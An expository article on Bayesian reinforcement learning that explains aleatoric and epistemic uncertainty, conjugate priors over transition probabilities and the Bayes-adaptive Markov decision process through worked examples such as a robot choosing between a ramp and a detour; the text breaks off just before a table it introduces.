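# Bayesian reinforcement learning as a treatment of unknown model parameters

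## Two kinds of uncertainty about a controlled system

Bayesian reinforcement learning is a family of methods for choosing actions in a system that the decision-maker (the "agent") only partly understands. The agent starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities that govern the system, updates it as data come in, and uses it to choose actions. The methods combine reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, with Bayesian statistics, which represents incomplete knowledge by probabilities. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) surveyed the field in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* and recommended the approach partly because it treats unknown parameters explicitly. They considered the non-Bayesian ways of doing so either very conservative or computationally infeasible. However, the Bayesian approach requires an initial distribution,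 which someone who does not know how a system behaves may not have.

### Markov decision processes

The usual mathematical model of a controlled system is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. At each step the agent observes the current state *s* and takes an action *a*. The system then moves to a next state *s′* with probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*), and the agent collects a reward that depends on *s* and *a*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system reached that state.

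A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one action for each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

To solve an MDP is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

A delivery robot is at the foot of a ramp. It can try the ramp, which takes one minute and gets it to the top with probability θ; if it fails, it is back at the foot. Or it can use a detour, which takes three minutes and always works. The MDP has two states (foot and top), two actions, and no discounting, with a reward of −1 for each ramp attempt and −3 for the detour. A robot that always tries the ramp needs 1/θ attempts on average, so its expected return is −1/θ, against −3 for the detour. The ramp is therefore better when θ is above 1/3, and the detour is better when θ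 is below it. For example, the ramp takes two minutes on average if θ = 0.5 and five if θ = 0.2.

Anyone who knows θ can calculate the best action, and the same holds in principle for larger systems. The running example of Ghavamzadeh and colleagues is an online shop, where the state describes a customer and the contents of the cart, the actions are product suggestions, and the transition probabilities describe how customers respond. A retailer who knows those probabilities has a planning problem, while one who doesn't has a reinforcement learning problem and must learn how customers respond while trying to sell to them. This is difficult because the agent's policy determines which data it gets, so a robot that always takes the detour learns nothing about the ramp.

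### Randomness and ignorance

Even an operator who knew θ exactly could not say how long the next delivery would take. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in a system's outcomes that would remain if its parameters were known. An operator who does not know θ also has epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge about the system that more data can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with two questions. Will this coin land heads or tails? Does the Swahili word "kichwa" mean head or tail? A person might give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the second question. Both kinds of uncertainty can also apply to the same object. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (O'Donoghue, 2018) describes someone who flips a biased coin to learn its bias. The estimate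 of the bias becomes more precise with every flip, but the flips remain just as random.

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish "internal" from "parametric" uncertainty about an MDP's return and explain each with an experiment. The first experiment runs the same policy many times in one fixed MDP, and internal uncertainty is the variation in the returns. On a ramp with θ = 0.5, for example, a robot that always tries the ramp may take one minute on one delivery and four on another, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 2. The second experiment draws many MDPs from a distribution and runs the policy many times in each, and parametric uncertainty is the variation in the average returns. If θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2, the averages are two minutes and five minutes, and their variance is 2.25.

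The source of the doubt does not matter for a single attempt at the ramp. If θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2, the probability of success is 0.35, the same as if θ were known to be 0.35. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way, but reply that a decision-maker can frequently delay, decline or gather information first. Repeated attempts are enough to make the source matter. A robot that keeps trying a ramp with a known θ of 0.35 needs 2.9 minutes on average, which is faster than the detour. If θ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2, the same policy needs 3.5 minutes on average, which is slower than the detour.

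Calculating the last figure, 3.5, requires a distribution from which to draw θ, as does the whole experiment on parametric uncertainty. An operator who knows only that θ is one of the two values is also uncertain about θ, but has no such distribution and so cannot calculate the figure.

### The dispute over the two words

In machine learning more widely, the two terms have become confusing. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that researchers need several concepts but have only two words, so a single word now covers clearly different quantities. Most of these quantities are entropies, which measure how unpredictable an outcome is. Entropy is one bit for a fair coin flip and zero for a certain outcome.

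The ramp is enough to show how far apart the quantities can lie. Under even chances of 0.5 and 0.2, the outcome of the next attempt has an entropy of 0.93 bits. "Epistemic uncertainty" may then mean any of the following:

- the entropy of the parameter θ itself, which is 1 bit;
- the information about θ that one more attempt yields on average, which is 0.07 bits;
- the fall in the entropy of the prediction after unlimited data, which is 0.21 bits if θ is really 0.2, and *minus* 0.07 bits if θ is really 0.5, because a ramp that works half the time is harder to predict than the operator had supposed.

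The term "aleatoric uncertainty" has similar problems. A popular formula averages the entropy over the candidate values of θ and gives 0.86 bits, though the ramp's actual randomness is either 1 bit or 0.72 bits. The term is also used for the spread of the training data or of the test data, and a model's predictions may not match either. Bickford Smith and colleagues regard the popular formulas as estimates, which can be poor when there is little data. They would instead start from a decision and its losses, defining uncertainty as the loss an agent expects from its best action under its current beliefs. The reducible part is how much the agent can expect that loss to fall if it gathers data in a specified way.

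Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, also find that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" inconsistently. They count seven schools of thought, one of which calls uncertainty epistemic merely if the practitioner intends to reduce it, and aleatoric otherwise. In their example, a learner has ruled out every value of a success probability except 0 and 1. Researchers who measure epistemic uncertainty by how much the remaining models disagree would say it is at its maximum, while those who count the remaining models would say it is close to its minimum.

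In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the uncertainty that more training data removes, contradicts its usual measure, the information that the unknown parameter carries about the outcome in question. In Young's construction, all training data come from a region where outcomes are fair coin flips, but the question concerns a second region, where a hidden bit fixes the outcome. By the usual measure, all the uncertainty about the second region is epistemic. No amount of data from the first region reduces it, but one observation from the second removes it. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on how data are collected. The robot that always takes the detour is in the same position, except that it can change its policy to collect the data it lacks.

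The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty also depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs (2025)* illustrates this with the coin. Someone who knew its full physical state could predict the toss better than chance, and what had counted as randomness would turn out to be ignorance. Similarly, if the robot's failures on the ramp came mostly from a wet surface, a moisture sensor would make them easier to predict. The distinction is still useful for MDPs, although neither kind of uncertainty is a property of the system alone. Once the modeller has chosen the states, the actions and the unknown parameters, aleatoric uncertainty is what remains when the parameters are known, and epistemic uncertainty is the lack of knowledge of them.

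### A car of uncertain mass

Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) use a car to illustrate two kinds of uncertainty in *Decision-making under uncertainty*, a position paper on planning and control. The same force will not bring the car to the same speed every time, because of small effects that nobody can determine accurately enough. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and probabilities describe it well. Suppose the engineers also know only that the car's mass is between 950 and 1,050 kg. This uncertainty is epistemic, and weighing the car more accurately would reduce it. The mass matters for control because it changes how the car responds to a given force. Ignoring friction, a force of 2,000 newtons applied for five seconds from rest brings the lightest such car to about 10.5 metres per second and the heaviest to about 9.5.

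Without further information on how likely the different values of the car's mass are, Badings and colleagues see "no logical justification for taking a stochastic perspective" on how the car will behave. Where such information exists, they accept that probabilistic models can capture not only randomness but also epistemic uncertainty, as Bayesian approaches commonly do.

Badings and Jansen, who wrote the position paper with Simão and Suilen, had argued similarly before. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022), Badings, Romao and colleagues design a controller for a drone that flies in wind and has a mass somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can supply probabilities for the wind, but nothing supplies them for the mass, so the controller must reach its goal with at least a required probability whatever the mass turns out to be. The paper calls a probabilistic model of the mass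 "unrealistic", which is milder than saying it has no logical justification. It also cites Hüllermeier and Waegeman for the premise that purely probabilistic approaches fail to capture epistemic uncertainty. But Hüllermeier and Waegeman object only that a *single* distribution over outcomes fails to separate ignorance from randomness. They say explicitly that they do not question the probabilistic approach in general, and they list distributions over models, alongside sets of models, as a principled way to represent what a learner does not know. The stronger claim about the car therefore needs its own argument, which depends on whether a prior distribution can express ignorance.

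The ramp resembles the car, except that its unknown parameter is itself a probability. Badings and colleagues describe such cases as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty. When an agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set, they use robust MDPs, which keep the whole set. The agent then commonly plans for the worst case in that set.

### Bayes' rule and two meanings of "likelihood"

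An agent that does have a distribution revises it by Bayes' rule. With θ for the unknown parameter and D for the data, the rule reads

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

Here p(θ) is the prior, the distribution over the parameter before observing the data, and p(θ | D) is the posterior, the distribution after observing it. The likelihood function p(D | θ) is the probability of the observed data as a function of the parameter. The denominator only rescales the result so that it adds up to one. It becomes a sum when θ has finitely many possible values.

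Suppose the robot's operator assigns θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2 a prior probability of one half each, and the first attempt fails. A failure has probability 0.5 if θ = 0.5 and 0.8 if θ = 0.2. Multiplying these likelihoods by the prior gives 0.25 and 0.40, and dividing by their sum, 0.65, gives posterior probabilities of about 0.38 and 0.62. The likelihoods add up to 1.3, so they cannot be the probabilities of the two values of θ. They follow from the definition of θ, but the operator had to choose the prior because nothing about the ramp determines it.

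The word "likelihood" is ambiguous in the argument about the car. Badings and colleagues use it in its everyday sense, for how probable each value of the mass is. In Bayes' rule this is the prior, and later in the paper they do refer to a "prior distribution" over the parameter. Statisticians use "likelihood" for the probability of the data given the mass. A reader who takes the word in that sense will wrongly think that a good measuring instrument meets the paper's condition for a Bayesian treatment.

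Suppose the engineers put the car on a scale whose errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 kg, and the scale reads 1,010 kg. That reading is about 20 times as probable if the car weighs 1,000 kg as if it weighs 960 kg. The factor of 20 comes from the scale's error distribution and does not depend on prior beliefs about the car. The probability that the car weighs 1,000 kg rather than 960 kg does depend on those beliefs. It is 95 percent if the prior odds between the two masses are even, and 50 percent if they are 20 to 1 in favour of 960 kg. Records of what cars of this model weigh might settle the prior odds. The interval from 950 to 1,050 kg cannot, since it excludes some masses without ranking the rest. Engineers who have only the scale and the interval have a likelihood function but no prior, so they cannot use Bayes' rule to compute a posterior until they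 find or choose a prior.

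## Prior and posterior distributions over transition probabilities

Once an agent has a prior, the rest of the calculation is mechanical. The robot's operator has so far considered only two values of θ, the probability that an attempt at the ramp succeeds. In most problems, an unknown probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and the MDP has many of them. The standard approach is to choose the prior from a family of distributions that can be updated by Bayes' rule simply by counting observed transitions.

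### Counting successes and failures

Suppose the operator gives all values of θ the same prior density. The robot then tries the ramp ten times and succeeds eight times. For a given θ, that sequence of outcomes has probability θ⁸(1 − θ)². Bayes' rule multiplies this likelihood by the constant prior and rescales the result:

p(θ | D) ∝ θ⁸(1 − θ)²

The Beta distribution with parameters α and β has a density proportional to θ^(α−1)(1 − θ)^(β−1), so the uniform prior is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds one to α and each failure adds one to β, regardless of order. After eight successes and two failures, the posterior is Beta(9, 3). Statisticians call such a prior "conjugate" because the posterior belongs to the same family. The agent therefore never has to compute the integral in Bayes' rule.

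The probability that the next attempt succeeds, called the predictive probability, is the posterior mean α/(α + β), here 9/12 = 0.75. It is lower than the observed frequency of 0.8 because it is a weighted average of that frequency and the prior mean of 0.5, with weights of 10/12 and 2/12. After 80 successes in 100 attempts, the posterior is Beta(81, 21) and the predictive probability is 0.79.

A Beta distribution with mean *m* has variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(α + β + 1), which *Research Note on Uncertain Probabilities and Abstract Argumentation* (2022) equates with epistemic uncertainty. The standard deviation of θ is 0.29 before any attempts, 0.12 after 8 successes in 10, and 0.04 after 80 in 100. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, so ten times as much data cuts it to about a third.

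### One distribution for each state and action

An action with more than two possible next states needs a Dirichlet distribution, which has one count φ for each of them. Its density over the probabilities p₁, …, p_k is proportional to the product of the terms pᵢ^(φᵢ−1). When the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and reaches *s′*, it adds one to the count φ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) and leaves all other counts alone. The predictive probability is again the count divided by the total:

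P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, φ) = φ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) / Σ φ(*s*, *a*, *s″*)

The sum in the denominator runs over all possible next states *s″*.

Suppose the robot can also get stuck halfway up the ramp, and that one of its two failures happened this way. Starting from a count of 1 for each outcome, the counts after ten attempts are 9 for the top, 2 for the foot and 2 for halfway. The predictive probability of reaching the top is 9/13, or 0.69. With the same number of successes, it was 0.75 when the model had only two outcomes.

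A whole MDP has one Dirichlet distribution for each state-action pair. The Chain, a common test problem, has five states and two actions, so an agent that knows nothing of its structure keeps ten distributions with five counts each. According to *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most work in Bayesian reinforcement learning uses Dirichlet distributions. Without prior knowledge, a common choice is to start every count at 1, as *Evolving Robustness–Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) notes, but the choice of starting counts is disputed.

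### What one predictive probability hides

An operator has two coins, knows that the first is fair, and has a uniform prior over the bias of the second. Each coin has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the next toss, but the probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the first coin and 1/3 for the second. This is because a first head is evidence that the second coin favours heads. It updates the prior from Beta(1, 1) to Beta(2, 1), under which another head has a probability of 2/3, so the probability of two heads is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

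If the operator knew the second coin's bias, its tosses would be independent too, so the dependence comes entirely from epistemic uncertainty. If θ has mean *m* and variance *v*, two successes in a row have probability *m*² + *v*, compared with *m*² if the outcomes were independent. For the second coin, the probability is 1/4 + 1/12 = 1/3.

*From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. One agent believes that each toss of a coin independently lands heads with probability 2/3. Another assigns probability 2/3 to the coin always landing heads and 1/3 to it always landing tails. Both assign probability 1/3 to tails on the next toss, but the probability of ten tails in a row is about 1 in 59,000 for the first agent and still 1/3 for the second.

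Such differences can change the best decision. In another of their examples, a service recommends two of four films to a customer and succeeds if the customer enjoys at least one. The customer is equally likely to be of either of two types. One type almost certainly likes the first film and dislikes the second, and the other type has the opposite preference. The remaining two films appeal moderately to both types. Each of these moderate films has a 62 percent chance of success on its own, compared with 50 percent for each of the first two. But recommending both moderate films fails more than one time in ten, while recommending the first two almost never fails. The four separate percentages are therefore not enough to identify the better pair.

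*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) describes neural networks that can represent this dependence. They take an additional random input, and averaging over it produces joint predictions that can differ from the product of the individual predictions.

### Planning with the average model

The posterior's mean model is an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are the predictive probabilities. Using it in place of the posterior is simpler but loses epistemic uncertainty, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe as "averaged out" in such predictions. The mean model therefore treats the second coin as if it were the first. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* that the mean model can be random even when every candidate system is deterministic.

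The ramp example shows how large the resulting error can be. Under the uniform prior, the mean model has θ = 0.5 and predicts that a robot that always tries the ramp needs two minutes on average. Averaging 1/θ over the prior instead gives an infinite expected time, because the expected time grows without limit as θ approaches 0, even though very small values of θ are improbable. After 8 successes in 10 attempts, the two estimates are close, at 1.33 and 1.38 minutes.

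Luis and colleagues give two conditions under which the mean model predicts the correct expected return for a fixed policy. The unknown transition probabilities of different states must be independent, and the agent must never visit a state twice in the same run. The second condition fails on the ramp because each failure returns the robot to the foot. Luis and colleagues do not consider this condition restrictive, since one can add the time to the state, so that "foot at minute one" and "foot at minute two" are different states. On the ramp, however, both new states share the same unknown θ, which violates the first condition.

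The mean model remains popular because planning with a changing posterior is usually intractable. *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) plans on the mean model but calculates epistemic uncertainty separately. It replaces the estimated reward with a weighted average of that estimate and the epistemic uncertainty. The less the agent knows about an action, the more weight the uncertainty gets. This encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions without relying on poor estimates of their rewards.

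### Splitting the variance of returns

With the whole posterior, an agent can calculate how much of its uncertainty about the return is of each kind. Write *G* for the return of a fixed policy and *M* for the unknown model. The law of total variance states that

Var(*G*) = Var(E[*G* | *M*]) + E(Var[*G* | *M*])

The first term, the epistemic part, is the variance of the average return across models. The second, the aleatoric part, is the variance of the return within a model, averaged over models. In the earlier example, with θ equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.2, the epistemic part is 2.25, the variance between the two average times. The variances within the two models are 2 and 20, so the aleatoric part is their average, 11.

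For the Beta posteriors, the same calculation gives the following results.

| What the operator knows | Expected time (minutes) | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes in 10 | 1.38 | 0.074 | 0.59 |
| 80 successes in 100 | 1.26 | 0.004 | 0.34 |
| θ is exactly 0.8 | 1.25 | 0 | 0.31 |

The epistemic part tends to zero as data accumulate. The aleatoric part is an average over the values of θ that the operator still considers possible, so it also changes, even though the ramp does not. With little data, this average is only an estimate of the ramp's randomness.

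*Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation* (Valdettaro and Faisal, 2024) applies the law of total variance to MDPs with finitely many states. The method uses a fixed dataset to compute a Dirichlet posterior over the transition probabilities for each state and action. It then draws many models from the posterior and solves two systems of linear equations for each, which give the exact mean and variance of the return from every state under that model. The variance of the means estimates the epistemic part of the return's variance, and the mean of the variances estimates the aleatoric part.

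Earlier work estimated the mean and variance by simulating runs in each sampled model. With a discount factor of 0.999, each run would have to last more than ten thousand steps for the estimates to be accurate enough. The exact solution avoids these long runs, but its computation time grows with the cube of the number of states.

Valdettaro and Faisal tested the method on a grid with a goal and a cliff, where a random push sometimes moves the agent down regardless of its action. The epistemic part shrank with more data, and the aleatoric part was larger when the push was more frequent. They compared the method with an earlier one that trains several neural networks and measures their disagreement. The earlier method's epistemic uncertainty ended up low even with only 25 observed transitions in a grid that has 80. All the networks had learned from the same estimated transition frequencies,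 so they could agree even if those estimates were poor.

In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) propose a basic test for such methods: an agent that trains longer in one environment should become less epistemically uncertain about it. A Dirichlet posterior passes because its counts only grow. They compare four neural-network methods and credit only one with this property. Dropout, which repeats a prediction with randomly chosen parts of the network switched off, provably lacks it.

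### Unknown rewards and continuous states

Most of this work treats the rewards as known. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues explain that designers usually set the rewards, whereas the dynamics are hard to model in advance. Where rewards are unknown, the same counting often works. A Beta distribution suits a reward that is either 0 or 1, such as a reward of 1 when a customer buys a product, and a Dirichlet distribution suits a finite list of possible rewards. For real-valued rewards, a common model is a normal distribution with unknown mean and standard deviation. The prior needs care in this case because a uniform prior on the standard deviation can make the posterior converge to zero spread.

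Counting fails when the state is continuous, like the speed of a car, since the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. One alternative is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. Its kernel specifies how strongly the values at two inputs are correlated. If engineers expect a car's response to vary smoothly with the force, for example, they can learn a lot from a test at 2,000 newtons about the response at 2,100, but little about the response at 5,000. The posterior mean and variance have exact formulas, and the variance is larger far from the data. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) uses a Gaussian process to predict how much the state will change, given the current state and action.

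Larger systems often use an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately to predict the next state. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) weights all members equally and splits the variance of their predictions by the same law as above. The average of the members' own variances is the aleatoric part, and the spread of their means is the epistemic part. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts with equal weights, then applies Bayes' rule by multiplying each network's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. This gives a posterior, but only over the networks in the ensemble, so reweighting cannot produce a network that describes the system well if none of them already does.

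### Priors for structured systems

With a separate distribution for each state-action pair, the agent learns about each pair only from data on that pair. Suppose the building has a second ramp that the robot has never tried. Under independent uniform priors, the predictive probability of success there stays at 0.5, however well the robot does on the first ramp. The simplest remedy is to tie the parameters by assuming that both ramps have the same θ and pooling their counts. After 8 successes in 10 attempts on the first ramp, the predictive probability is 0.75 for both.

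Tying can greatly reduce the number of distributions to learn. In the Chain, each action has its intended effect with probability 0.8 and the opposite effect otherwise. A designer who knows that this probability is the same for both actions in all five states can replace the ten Dirichlet distributions with a single Beta distribution. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note one disadvantage, which is that someone has to specify the groups by hand. They add that a grouping coarser than is strictly correct may still be preferable, because pooling more data makes the estimates less variable, though it also adds some bias.

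A hierarchical prior is a compromise between independence and tying. Each ramp has its own θ, drawn from a common distribution that is itself uncertain. For example, the operator might consider two kinds of building equally likely. The ramps' success probabilities follow Beta(3, 1), with a mean of 0.75, in one kind and Beta(1, 3), with a mean of 0.25, in the other. Eight successes in ten on the first ramp favour the better kind by 7.5 to 1, so the predictive probability of success on the untried ramp rises from 0.5 to 0.69.

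With a hierarchical prior, an agent can also learn the groups themselves. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe methods that keep a posterior over which states belong together, without fixing the number of groups in advance. Similar methods let an agent that faces many tasks learn how many classes of MDP there are and what each is like, instead of averaging all tasks into one model.

Sparse priors deal with large numbers of possible next states. Valdettaro and Faisal used intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, which earlier researchers had sorted into 752 states and 25 treatments. With a starting count of 1 for each next state, ten observations of a treatment leave at least 97 percent of the predictive probability on next states that never followed it in the data. Valdettaro and Faisal first chose the starting count that best fitted the records, 0.072, which still leaves at least 83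 percent on such states. Under this posterior, a treatment that had failed in each of a few attempts could rank above one with a long record of rare successes, because most of the less-tried treatment's predictive probability lay on outcomes that had never been observed after it.

They therefore allowed only the next states that had actually followed the treatment in the records, plus death. This is deliberately pessimistic, since the only unobserved outcome it allows is the worst one. They say a key limitation of their method is that its results are sensitive to the prior. They cite a less drastic alternative, a hierarchical prior, with which the feasible next states can be learned from the data. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) allows starting counts of zero, which keep the probability of a next state at zero until the agent observes it.

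The structure of the model can be uncertain too. A robot's state might consist of its position, its battery charge and the wetness of the floor, each depending on only some of the others. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe a method by Ross and Pineau that keeps a joint posterior over the pattern of dependence and the transition probabilities. In some of Ross and Pineau's tests, learning both was more efficient than learning only the probabilities with the correct pattern given.

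### Assumptions behind the counts

The basic Dirichlet model assumes that the parameters for different states and actions are independent, which lets the agent update one distribution at a time. Tied and hierarchical priors relax this assumption.

The model also assumes fixed dynamics, which *Full Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via LF-IBIS* (2026) describes as common in the field. Adding up counts gives an attempt from last year the same weight as one from today, which is a mistake if the ramp has worn smooth since. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026) drops this assumption and uses Gaussian processes for a system whose dynamics differ between episodes.

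Finally, the designer must know the full list of states, since a state without a count has no probability of occurring. The agent must also be able to tell which state it is in. If the robot's sensors cannot distinguish the foot of the ramp from halfway up, it does not know which count to increase. It must then keep a distribution over the possible sets of counts, and Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that the number of possible sets grows exponentially with the length of the history.

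## Acting on a posterior: the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process

An agent's counts summarise what it has learned but do not determine which action it should take. Each action brings a reward and also changes the counts, so an action with a small immediate reward may still be worthwhile for what the agent learns from it. The Bayes-adaptive MDP accounts for both effects by including the counts in the state.

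### Counts as part of the state

A state of the Bayes-adaptive MDP, or "hyper-state", is a pair (*s*, φ) of the physical state *s* and all the current counts φ. The actions and rewards are those of the original MDP. In the definition that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues give, action *a* leads from (*s*, φ) to (*s′*, φ′) with probability

P′(*s′*, φ′ | *s*, φ, *a*) = φ(*s*, *a*, *s′*) / Σ φ(*s*, *a*, *s″*)

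if φ′ is φ with one added to the count φ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and with probability zero otherwise. The fraction is the predictive probability of reaching *s′*. The new counts add no randomness of their own, because they follow from the old counts and the observed transition.

On the ramp with a uniform prior, the robot starts at the foot with counts (1, 1). An attempt takes it to the top with counts (2, 1) or back to the foot with counts (1, 2), each with probability 1/2. From the second of these hyper-states, the next attempt succeeds with probability 1/3. The unknown θ appears nowhere in these probabilities, so the Bayes-adaptive MDP is an ordinary MDP whose transition probabilities are all known. Its optimal values satisfy the usual Bellman equation:

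V\*(*s*, φ) = max over *a* of [ R(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*, φ) V\*(*s′*, φ′) ]

The sum runs over the next states *s′*, and φ′ denotes the counts after the move to *s′*. The value of a hyper-state is the reward of the best action plus the discounted average value of the hyper-states that action leads to.

In the original MDP, the best policy depends on the history, since the robot should behave differently after three failures than after none. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) points out that in the Bayes-adaptive MDP, the same policy depends only on the current hyper-state. An agent can therefore find this policy by backward induction, which solves the last decision first and works back to the present.

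For a single delivery, one more attempt after *k* failures takes a minute and saves the three-minute detour with probability 1/(*k* + 2). The first attempt is worthwhile because it saves 1.5 minutes on average, the second breaks even, and the third is not worthwhile. A robot that tries once and takes the detour if it fails needs 2.5 minutes on average. If the robot has a second delivery to make by the same route, a second attempt on the first delivery also becomes worthwhile, because a success would save the detour and cut the expected time of the next delivery from 3 minutes to 2.4. The expected saving is 1/3 × (3 + 0.6) = 1.2 minutes, which is more than the minute the attempt takes.

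### Two pulls

A bandit problem is an MDP with a single state, in which each action (an "arm") gives a reward. Suppose an agent has two arms and two pulls. One arm always gives a reward of 0.55. The other gives a reward of 1 with unknown probability θ and 0 otherwise. The agent has a uniform prior over θ.

On a single pull, the unknown arm is worth only 0.5, so the sure arm is better. If the agent takes the sure arm twice, it gets 1.10. If it tries the unknown arm first, it can choose the second pull in the light of the result. After a success, the predictive probability of another is 2/3, so it stays with the unknown arm. After a failure, that probability is 1/3, so it takes the sure payment. The expected total is

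0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

Trying the unknown arm first is therefore slightly better. The agent gives up 0.05 on the first pull and raises the expected reward of the second by 0.058. With a sure payment of *c*, the two plans are equally good when 5/6 + *c*/2 = 2*c*, or *c* = 5/9. If *c* is greater than 5/9, the agent should never try the unknown arm.

The break-even payment rises with the number of pulls because the agent has longer to use what it learns. It is 0.50 for one pull, 0.56 for two and 0.59 for three. If the pulls never end and rewards are discounted, the break-even payment is the arm's Gittins index, which is about 0.70 for a discount factor of 0.9.

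The calculation includes no reward for learning. The agent tries an arm with a lower expected payment only because doing so raises its expected total. Ma and Lee's method has to reward uncertainty explicitly because it plans on the mean model, in which there is nothing left to learn. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimal exploration reduces only uncertainty whose reduction raises future returns. For example, if a third arm's success probability were known only to lie between 0 and 0.5, the agent would never try it, because no result could make it better than the sure payment of 0.55.

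### The parameter as a hidden state

In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent does not see the state. It receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. An MDP with unknown parameters is a POMDP whose state is the pair (*s*, θ), of which the agent observes only *s*. θ never changes, and the agent's belief about it is the posterior.

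A belief contains everything in the agent's history that bears on the future, and the agent always knows its own belief. Any POMDP therefore becomes a fully observable MDP when the belief is used as the state. If the hidden part of the POMDP's state is the model's unknown parameters, the result is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, where counts describe the belief compactly. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, in a chapter with Nikos Vlassis, conclude that the best policy for this POMDP automatically strikes the best balance between exploring and exploiting. They add that this assumes an accurate prior and exact computation, which are rare in practice.

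In this formulation, the agent never expects free information to lower its return. Each plan for the two pulls has an expected return for each value of θ. Taking the sure arm twice returns 1.10 whatever θ is, while trying the unknown arm and leaving it after a failure returns θ + θ² + 0.55(1 − θ). The agent values a plan by averaging its return over the posterior, so the plan's value is a linear function of the posterior. The value of the best plan is the maximum of these linear functions and is therefore convex, so its average after an observation is at least as high as its value before. However, this average uses the agent's own predictive probabilities. If these are wrong, an observation can make the agent's decisions worse on average.

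### From dual control to the Bayes-adaptive MDP

Ghavamzadeh and colleagues trace the idea to the theory of dual control, which Feldbaum introduced in 1961 for continuous systems with unknown parameters. The control is called "dual" because its signal both steers the system and tests how it responds. Riordon's *Adaptive Control of Discrete State Markov Processes* (1967) brought such control problems closer to MDPs by making states, controls and time discrete.

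Operations researchers also reached this formulation. Van Hee (1978) credits Richard Bellman, the founder of dynamic programming, with the observation that an unknown system becomes a known one if the state includes the distribution over the parameter. Bellman published it in 1961, the year of Feldbaum's work. Silver (1963), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, developed two kinds of prior. One assigns probabilities to a short list of candidate transition matrices, like the operator who considers only θ = 0.5 and θ = 0.2. The other places a "multidimensional Beta" distribution, now better known as the Dirichlet, on each row of the matrix. Silver mainly studied how many observations to buy before deciding whether to use a system at all, a problem in which learning comes before acting.

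In the Bayes-adaptive MDP, learning and acting happen together. Martin's *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* (1967), a book based on a 1965 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave an early full treatment and computed values by successive approximation. According to van Hee, Hinderer gave the first systematic proof that the transformed problem is equivalent to the original in 1970, for countable sets of states and actions. Satia and Lave's *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (1973) studied the Bayesian problem alongside a game-theoretic one in which the unknown probabilities take their worst or best possible values. The returns in these two cases gave lower and upper bounds for the Bayesian problem.

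Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002), established the name. It kept the full Bayesian formulation but replaced exact solution with simulation and approximate value functions. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews agents that train on many tasks so that they can learn new ones quickly. It uses a version of the model in which rewards as well as transitions are unknown to describe what such agents should ideally do.

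### What Bayes-optimal means

A Bayes-optimal policy maximizes expected return under the agent's own prior. Van Hee notes that one policy is best for every parameter value only in trivial cases, so a decision-maker needs some such criterion for weighing the values against each other.

The weights can have different meanings. Duff defines optimal learning relative to the distribution of environments that the agent is likely to meet, so the Bayes-optimal policy earns the most on average across those environments. Van Hee also allows the prior to be a weight function that expresses how important the decision-maker considers each parameter value. The policy is then best by the decision-maker's own standard, but the prior need not reflect how likely each value is.

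The table below gives expected totals for the two pulls. The "known θ" agent knows the unknown arm's success probability, and the "mean model" agent plans as if θ were exactly 0.5.

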